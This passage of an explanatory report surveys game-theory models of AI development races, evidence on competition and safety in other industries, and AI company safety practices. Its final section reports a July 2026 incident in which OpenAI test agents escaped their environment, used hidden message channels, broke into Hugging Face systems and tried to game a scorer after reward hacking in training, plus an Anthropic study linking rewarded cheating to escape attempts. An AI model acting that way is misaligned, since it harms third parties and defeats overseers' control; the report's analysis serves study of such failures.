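| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
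| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk, as one would expect. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In their model, teams without this information all choose the same middling level of safety. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close has a reason to reduce its safety precautions.

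However, if skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67% when they know each other's capabilities and 78% when they don't. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

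These percentages depend on a scale on which zero safety means certain disaster and on a rule that the highest score always wins, so they are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing how a change in the race affects the risk, though that effect can also depend on the winning rule.

### Whether it helps to know what rivals are doing

Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states racing for a dangerous military technology, in which a lead makes winning more likely but not certain. A state whose score is d points ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins about 55% of the time if m is 1 and about 88% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's probability of winning approaches 1, which is its value in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

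More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the result. In the two-company example, for instance, if a lone fast company won only 60% of the time instead of 90%, the prisoner's dilemma would disappear if k were above about 0.03, and being careful would always be best if k were above about 0.23.

Luck also changes the effect of information. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and drastically cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually stronger. A race is therefore safer when both sides know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues studied only the most decisive race possible, which helps explain why they were more pessimistic about openness.

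The wartime race for the atomic bomb shows the first effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Better information might have removed one motive for the race, at least for Einstein.

However, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and others, who found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The later *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) concludes that a moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Yudkowsky wanted a safe AI project to be about two years ahead of everyone else. This lead would give the project time, but it could help less if a hostile rival responded by taking desperate risks.

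#### Seeing a rival stop

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each developer chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms each decide when to stop developing, and neither can restart. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both have stopped, and they can go on selling what they have built.

A firm in this model weighs the added risk of continuing against the profit it would gain if it alone continued. In one of the examples, β is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises profits, and γ measures how strongly a lead affects its share of the market. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time the risk of disaster reaches β + γ/2. If β is 2% a month and there is no contest for market share, the firms stop when the risk reaches 2% a month. If γ is 6%,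 they may continue until it reaches 5%, so competition makes them accept more risk before they stop.

Two competing firms may both keep going if each is slow to notice that the other has stopped. A firm that stops first earns less while its rival pulls ahead, and it is still exposed to the danger the rival creates. If it expects the rival to take too long to notice, stopping is not worthwhile. There is then an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is eventually certain.

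Fudenberg and Koh also consider two firms that would each stop immediately if the other did, but each suspects the other may never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible. Faster detection can make matters worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

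This gives a more hopeful view of transparency than *Racing to the Precipice* does. A company may speed up out of fear when it learns how strong a rival is, but evidence that the rival is holding back can make it safe to slow down. A laboratory could keep its models' capabilities private and still let outsiders confirm that it had paused a training run.

Secret models make restraint harder to sustain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the firms choose their speed at every moment, and a rival sees a new model only when its developer deploys it. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and both firms agree to match its pace. If one secretly develops at full speed and its models stay hidden for six months, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before the other can respond. For some levels of risk, the firms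 will keep to the agreed pace only if the delay before a rival sees new models is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten this delay.

### Whether safety research makes a race safer

A breakthrough that makes AI safer at every speed might not reduce the risk of disaster, because companies can give up some of the extra safety to go faster, like drivers who speed up because they have better brakes. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive model from the AI governance research group GovAI, lets users explore this effect.

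In the two-company example, a breakthrough that halves every risk can triple the chance of disaster. Suppose k is 0.8. At the original risks, both companies are careful and the chance of disaster is 5%. After the breakthrough, the chance is 2.5% if both are careful, 10% if one goes fast and 15% if both do. If its rival is careful, a company now gets a payoff of 0.882 by going fast and 0.878 by being careful. If its rival goes fast, it gets 0.765 by going fast and 0.738 by being careful. Both companies therefore go fast, which raises the chance of disaster to 15% and lowers each company's payoff from 0.855 to 0.765.

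This result depends on the numbers. If the breakthrough cut every risk tenfold, both companies would still go fast, but the chance of disaster would be only 3%. If k were 0.9, halving the risks would leave both companies careful and reduce the chance of disaster to 2.5%. The danger is greatest when a breakthrough is large enough to make companies speed up but too small to make going fast safe. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces the GovAI model, concludes only that technical safety research alone may not be enough, and still describes such research as plausibly extremely important.

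*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising the more careful developers does not reliably improve safety unless they care much more about it than their competitors do.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that safety research advances at a speed g, where 1 is the maximum speed of AI development. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Let λ be the "effective hazard", a measure of how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety. The outcome depends on two thresholds:

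- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a much smaller danger is enough to stop the race.

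The two models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about safety research. In the two-company example, a breakthrough makes going fast less risky. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that keep pace with safety face no risk at all, so faster safety research lets them grow faster safely, and they have less to gain by racing ahead. Their assumption seems reasonable if everyone can tell when safety has caught up. Nobody can yet do this reliably for AI, which makes the more pessimistic result harder to dismiss.

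### How much risk comes from the number of rivals

A developer that harms everyone suffers only part of the harm, as does a polluting factory. But a developer in a race also fears losing to someone else. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two pressures in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper models a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule chosen to serve their own interests, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%.

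Gan finds that the contest accounts for most of the gap in risk. Removing it first, while each laboratory still ignores the harm to the others, closes over 90% of the gap. But the two pressures reinforce each other, so the contest's share depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65%. This falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

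The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into research to improve their models, then works out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. This shows what would have to be true for laboratories to race that fast, but doesn't test whether it is true. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no contest in the model is strong enough to produce the assumed speed.

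Gan also finds that two possible remedies would help only partly. If a single laboratory slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only some of the benefit. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, instead of the 5% in the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, because the laboratories would be safer at each stage but would still have a strong incentive to hurry.

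More rivals make a race more dangerous in most of these models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though building artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. They do so because a firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning and can still suffer a disaster caused by another firm.

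*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning furthest and concludes that players may race however large the catastrophe would be. For example, suppose somebody is certain to deploy a system soon, and it will be equally dangerous whoever deploys it. Holding back then affects only who gets the prize. The possible disaster counts equally against racing and holding back, so making it ten times worse gives a developer no more reason to hold back.

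In the two-company example, the size of the disaster does matter, because each company's haste adds to the total risk. A frontier laboratory that speeds up probably adds some risk too, if only by leaving everyone less time. Someone who says "they would do it anyway" assumes this added risk is close to zero.

Some models, such as the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), instead assume that only the careless developer bears the risk. This assumption fits Cruise, the self-driving car company that lost its licence, better than it fits a catastrophe that would also harm careful developers. It also gives companies in the model a stronger reason to be careful, so a reassuring result from such a model may not apply to a catastrophic step.

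### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can also cause a catastrophe without competing. Suppose five developers could each take a step that would be catastrophic. All want what is best for humanity, but each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the step to be safe. The chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With ten developers it is about 40%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how, when any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic actor's judgement decides whether it is taken. If each of N actors independently has a probability p of wrongly taking the step, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The problem resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value.

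One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they became the country's most reviled pest.

The developer that acts in such a case is sleepwalking, because it has missed or discounted a danger that the others recognised. An agreement to remove competitive pressure would not help, because no developer was under such pressure. But a race can make the mistake more likely by giving a developer a selfish reason to believe that the step is safe.

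#### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each actor share its evidence, allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic member of the group, or defer to a group decision such as a majority vote. They calculate how cautious an actor should be in a simple case where both the true value of a step and the errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An actor that knew the true value would go ahead at anything above zero. With two actors relying on estimates, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1.

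Scientists have sometimes deferred to a group in this way. In 1974 American microbiologists decided to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone is often beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with the same access would presumably have objected. They accept that dissidents have brought about much of what people now regard as progress. But they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures, and that most past societies were too hostile to independent action. The objection is weaker for a catastrophic step because nobody could undo it.

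#### Shared mistakes and watchful rivals

The 23% figure assumes that the developers err independently, but in practice they read the same research, hire from one another and use similar tests. If all five always made the same judgement, the chance that one of them took the step would be 5%. If they shared a judgement half of the time and judged independently the rest of the time, it would be about 14%. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledge in a 2013 working version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* that real actors are likely to have overlapping information.

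However, shared errors make it more likely that all five developers are wrong together. The chance is about one in 3 million if their judgements are independent, but one in 20 if they always agree, in which case no dissenter can warn the others.

Developers also watch one another. Suppose a company initially thinks a step is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. It and four rivals judge the step independently, and it knows that each has a 5% chance of being wrong, whether the step is safe or dangerous. If it judges the step safe but learns that all four rivals judged it dangerous, it should conclude that danger is nearly 7,000 times as likely as safety. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect all actors, and Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational ones can correct for it.

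That correction is harder to make in a race. A rival that has not taken a step may be unable to take it yet, so its inaction is weak evidence that the step is dangerous. The first company to reach a new capability has no rival's decision to learn from. Watching rivals can also spread a mistake. In the two-company example with k = 0.7, a careful company that sees its rival go fast will do the same, even if it still thinks the rival has misjudged the risk.

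The curse can also prevent a good decision when everyone has to agree. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only after every signatory has ratified it. Suppose a pause would be good for all five developers, but each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. If the pause needs all five to agree, there is again about a 23% chance that at least one will refuse and prevent it.

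## What competition has done to safety in practice

Models of AI races rest on assumptions about how much a developer gains by being careless. In other industries, economists have measured how safety changed when firms came under pressure. Some studies found that it worsened and others that it improved. Most of them measured the effects of financial pressure in general, and competition is only one cause of that pressure.

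### Industries where pressure did harm

The most direct evidence that competition does harm comes from car exhaust tests. New York State licenses private garages to run the tests at a fixed price. A garage that fails a car risks losing the owner's repair business, because the owner can try the garage down the road. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so about one in every 100 cars that should have failed got through. The first nearby rival had roughly three times that effect.

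The increase did not appear at 442 garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. It also disappeared for cars built from 2001 onwards, for which the test was harder to fake. Both findings suggest that garages with many neighbours were not simply testing better cars. New garages responded about four times as strongly to competition as established ones, perhaps because they were desperate for customers. About three-quarters of the new garages closed within two years.

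Competition was probably not the main reason for the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier estimates that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed, although those estimates are for an older test that was easier to manipulate.

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied investor pressure and workplace injuries using 35,350 annual workplace records from 868 US firms between 2002 and 2011. They compared firms that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with the rest, because those firms are the most likely to have strained to reach their targets. OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness each year at those firms, compared with one in 27 at the others, a difference of about 12%. The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending,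 which includes training and supervision.

Investor attention can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that firms followed by more analysts had fewer injuries and discussed safety more on their earnings calls.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injuries also rise when firms are short of money. Its main sample was 43,721 annual workplace records from 2,251 US firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, injuries were 5.6% higher the following year. A badly run firm may have both debts and accidents, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the credit freeze of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries generally fell when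 firms had more cash and rose when they had less. The oil test relied on only 19 oil-producing firms, but any rival explanation would have to fit all three events.

The evidence from airlines is less clear. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate about 7.4% lower the next year, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was strongest at small airlines, and the largest showed no clear link. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) later studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. BYU reported that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, and became 7% less likely for every 10% by which it missed or beat the target.

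Airlines in serious trouble look dangerous in Rose's data and fairly safe in Madsen's. Madsen's result is closer to Caskey and Ozel's. A manager just short of a target can reach it by postponing some maintenance, while one far short gains little by doing so.

### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, regulated utilities sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to companies that had to sell their electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at those that stayed under price regulation, and found that safety improved after the sales. Hausman's summary for a London School of Economics blog (2014) lists fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure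 for workers. Other researchers had found that the sold reactors were also generating much more electricity, so the safety gains did not come from running them less.

The improvement may be smaller than it first seemed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. Critics of the sales had predicted that reactors would become less safe, but even Lei and Tsai's figures show no sign of this.

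New management could also explain part of any improvement. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites a study in which unplanned outages at coal-fired power stations fell by 25% after Indian states transferred the stations to separate companies that the states still owned.

The deregulation of US airlines in 1978 is another test, because new competitors soon entered the market. Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, but the two findings are compatible because the industry as a whole was getting safer for other reasons, including better aircraft.

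### What seems to decide the effect

Competition rewards firms for giving customers what they want, so its effect on safety depends largely on whether customers want safety and can recognise it. The owner of a polluting car wants it to pass its emissions test, and other people breathe the fumes. An airline passenger wants safety but can't inspect the maintenance records. AI resembles both cases, because many customers prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, and they can't see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

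Nuclear operators had a strong commercial reason to avoid even minor accidents. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, and most of that is operating profit because uranium is cheap. A malfunction that closes the plant for a month costs nearly $29 million in lost revenue, before any repairs. Hausman thinks this is why competitive owners improved their maintenance, but stresses that the incentive depends on a regulator able to shut down an unsafe plant. An AI company whose model misbehaves can often keep selling it while engineers work on a fix.

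Who pays for the harm also matters. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary of their study, reports that the link between profit targets and injuries was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation. It was also weaker at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

Some people want to apply the same principle to AI through strict liability, which would make a company pay for harm its product caused even if nobody could show it had been careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that this might not work, and that it could discourage open-source development and push AI companies into competing with their own customers. A more basic problem in a catastrophe is that a company with $200 billion in assets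 that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most 2% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would reflect only a small part of the harm.

Hausman makes a similar point about nuclear power, where limited liability leaves operators without enough private incentive to prevent the worst accidents. The study could not directly measure the risk of those accidents, and its encouraging results concern frequent, minor events. AI companies may likewise become very good at preventing the failures that annoy customers without becoming any better at preventing a catastrophe.

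### Bankers who kept dancing

People often cite the 2008 banking crisis as a case of firms seeing a danger and carrying on because their rivals did. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He resigned over the bank's losses within four months, and the government had to rescue Citigroup in 2008.

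Prince was talking about loans that private equity firms used to buy companies. He later told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that no single bank could credibly withdraw from that business. Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, recalls in his memoir *On the Brink* that at a dinner in June 2007 Prince asked whether regulators could order the banks not to take such risks. This is good evidence that competition compelled Citigroup to keep lending, because Prince was asking, before the crisis, for a rule that would have restrained Citigroup along with its competitors.

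But the losses that did most to bring Citigroup down came from securities built out of mortgages, and the bank was mostly sleepwalking into those. It held about $43 billion of supposedly super-safe slices of these securities. Prince told the commission that it would not have been useful to be warned of a one-in-a-billion chance that $40 billion of top-rated assets would go bad, on a balance sheet of $2 trillion. The problem with such a figure, as with the collider estimates, was that the reasoning behind it could be wrong. Richard Bowen, a senior underwriter at Citigroup, had been warning colleagues since 2006 that most of the mortgages the bank was buying in his area did not meet the bank's own standards.

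The commission's majority concluded in 2011 that the crisis was avoidable, and that the leaders of finance had both ignored warnings and failed to understand the risks they were taking. The other four of the ten commissioners dissented, mostly over what had caused the crisis. The inquiry into Challenger had made much the same two criticisms of NASA's managers.

Many bankers seem not to have seen the crash coming, judging by what they did with their own homes. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the home purchases of 400 people who worked in mortgage securitisation. If they had known that prices were about to collapse, they should have sold or at least stopped buying, but they did no better than lawyers and stock analysts with no special knowledge of housing. Competition may still have helped to mislead them, since acting on doubts about the boom would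 have meant giving up a large bonus.

Some banks were more cautious. Goldman Sachs began to reduce its exposure to mortgages in December 2006, and JPMorgan Chase had largely avoided the worst mortgage securities. Both took government money in 2008, but they came through the crisis in much better shape than Citigroup. Prince may have been right that Citigroup would have lost business by withdrawing, but some of its competitors accepted that loss.

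### The organisations nobody investigates

People study the banking crisis, Challenger and the 737 MAX because they ended badly. These cases show clearly how a failure happened, but not how often the same behaviour leads to disaster.

Suppose 1,000 organisations do hazardous work, and 300 of them have let their safety standards slip. Over ten years, three of those 300 have a disaster, and so does one of the other 700. Investigators would find that standards had slipped in three of the four cases. However, 99% of the organisations with slipping standards had no disaster. They were about seven times as likely to have one as the others (1% against 0.14%), but calculating that requires data on the 996 organisations that nobody investigated.

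If 750 of the 1,000 organisations had let their standards slip, three disasters among them would be the same rate as one among the other 250. Slipping standards would then have made no difference, even though the four inquiries' findings would be the same as before.

Rose could calculate accident rates because regulators had counted every departure, including the millions without an accident. Nobody keeps a comparable record for AI. A useful one would cover every decision to release a model or use it internally, including those a company postponed or cancelled. For each decision, it would list the planned and actual days of testing, the results that would have stopped the release, any objections from staff, and whether a rival was about to launch something similar. A few dozen entries might be enough to show whether a rival's upcoming launch shortens testing. The launch would serve as a measure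 of competition, as the number of nearby garages did for Bennett and colleagues.

It would take far longer to learn anything about catastrophes, since one would hope for none. Near misses would help because they are more frequent. Rose's data for the 1980s show 87 reported incidents per million departures, against three accidents. But Rose warned that careful airlines might report a larger share of their incidents, as the better-led hospital teams did with drug errors, so somebody would have to check an AI company's reports.

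### Signs of pressure at AI companies

Without such a record, the evidence about AI companies consists of press reports, missing documents and outside ratings. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside testers now had only days to assess new models, compared with several months before, and they blamed competition. Some testers had less than a week to assess the forthcoming o3 model. OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023, and one person who tested it said that some dangerous capabilities had come to light only two months into the work.

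OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. That could be true, because a test that took a week of human effort in 2023 may now take an hour on a computer. But automation mostly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed, and if a capability takes two months to discover, nobody knew how to test for it at the start. The report is also old for this field, and the people it quoted were anonymous. It is good evidence that some testers felt rushed in early 2025, but weaker evidence about how OpenAI tests models now.

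#### Releases without safety reports

Developers usually publish a "system card" or "model card" with a new model, describing its tests and known risks. In 2025 three leading companies released models without one:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, calling it experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model.
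- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised the omission in the meantime.

Google said it had tested Gemini, and a missing model card does not prove otherwise, since a company in a hurry might reasonably finish the tests before the paperwork. The delay still matters because people were using the model before outsiders could check the tests. Few customers choose a chatbot by its model card, so a company loses little business by publishing late. One would expect companies under competitive pressure to cut back this kind of safety work first.

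#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, and none received better than a C+. The "existential safety" grade rates how well a company has prepared to control AI systems that could match or surpass people.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
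| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Four of the eight companies in both editions of the index got a lower grade in July, and only Meta's grade rose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the index's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

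OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its lower grade may reflect a very small change. Grades can also move because the indicators or reviewers change. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but an independent panel does the grading, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores combine technical assessment with matters such as governance and transparency, and do not certify how safely any particular model behaves.

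The three companies with the best safety grades also lead the field in capability, so the ranking does not support the idea that the most careless company wins. Perhaps, like Rose's profitable airlines, the leaders can afford more safety work, while those trying to catch up behave more like the new garages in New York. But Meta and xAI have had plenty of money, and leading companies also face more scrutiny, which could explain their better grades. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations. The index also provides little evidence about the effect of competition itself, because all nine companies face it and there are no AI developers without rivals to compare them with.

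#### Models that companies held back

Companies have sometimes delayed or restricted a model despite the competition. In February 2019, when OpenAI had few close rivals, it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to generate misleading text. It released the model in stages, ending with the full version in November. In July 2025, when it had many close rivals, it postponed a model whose weights anyone could download, saying it needed more time for safety tests. It released that model the following month.

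Anthropic provided a stronger example in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations, including large technology companies, access so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. It gave up sales of its most capable model while competing closely with OpenAI and Google.

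Holding the model back also had some commercial benefits for Anthropic, because it advertised the company's technical lead and won goodwill from companies that buy a lot of AI. The danger was unusually easy to see, since engineers could confirm each flaw for themselves, whereas a hidden goal in a model might leave no such clear evidence. Limiting outside access to a model also places no restriction on what the company does with it internally.

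Anthropic also seems to have been ahead of its rivals in this ability, so a short delay was unlikely to give them the market. *Racing to the Precipice* likewise finds that a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions without losing the race. Holding back a model while a competitor was already selling an equally good one would be more impressive.

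## OpenAI's July 2026 incident and the pauses that followed

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview before it had harmed anyone, but three months later OpenAI had to respond to harm its models had already done. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, but OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

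According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The break-in was serious but far from a catastrophe. It is unusually well documented, so we can follow what staff at a frontier laboratory noticed about their models and what they decided to do.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

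The dates below come from the technical report and from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account that OpenAI published the same day in August.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unapproved message channel, and cases of disallowed internet access | The activity went on |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a hacking test whose agents were using such a channel and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
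| 4–6 July | Agents' activity crashed an internal service, and responders found that someone or something had taken control of it | Staff took the service offline and repaired it |
| 7 July | Nothing new | Hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, although the break-in at Hugging Face was at its height | Tests continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe |
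| 19–21 July | A new alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

The advice of 27 June is the hardest decision to defend, because the responders had looked beyond the alert. They had found that agents in supposedly separate tests were leaving one another messages and using an internal service to get further into the network, which was not part of the test. The alert alone would have been easy to dismiss, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, and the on-call staff may have thought they were seeing a model do its job.

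OpenAI's repairs in the first week of July were more thorough, but staff treated the problem as faulty software. They closed the holes they knew about, reported a flaw to the software's maker and restarted the tests. Agents found another way onto the internet the next day. Rohin Shah had expected developers to find and fix the cause of such problems, but OpenAI fixed only the symptom.

This was partly because the leaders handling the July response did not know what their colleagues had found. OpenAI says they were unaware of the agents' message channel or what it meant, although one team had seen it in May and the June responders had traced it. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, which can happen without anyone hiding anything.

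The incident was a discounted danger, because people at OpenAI had warning signs in May and June. Normalisation of deviance may have contributed, since OpenAI calls cheating by models a common problem in training and testing. But the episode took weeks, whereas NASA had years to get used to damaged O-rings.

OpenAI admits most of this. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says they "should have". "Should" is more honest, because nobody doubts that an earlier response was possible. The difference may have mattered to OpenAI's lawyers, because Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

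OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to review the incident, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the request covered only 7 to 13 July, when the agents did the most damage. The review did not cover the decisions people made in May and June, so for those we mostly have OpenAI's word.

### What training had taught the models

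OpenAI trains its agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. Investigators reviewed the training records and found that the rewards had sometimes encouraged the kind of behaviour seen in July. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe off-limits parts of the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

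The tests then gave the agents a strong reason to look for shortcuts. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and some of those may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message channel, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They said the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks properly, and wanted to make the scorer accept those answers as legitimate. Press reports usually described the break-in instead as an attempt to steal the answers. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, the attack gained them nothing, because the company's own version of the scorer did not make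 the check they were trying to get around.

This makes the late-May sighting more important, because the research model was in training while the unapproved channel and the internet access were available. By leaving them open, OpenAI gave a model several weeks of practice in using them, and it thinks this kind of experience probably made the idea more obvious to the agents in July. If OpenAI had closed them in May, it might have changed what the model learned, instead of only being able to block the learned behaviour in July.

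Anthropic has tested whether cheating in training leads to worse behaviour later. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, some of them modelled on the OpenAI incident, the model then tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It had behaved much better before this training. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause such behaviour, although the simulations may not match real conditions and Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause.

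### The first pauses

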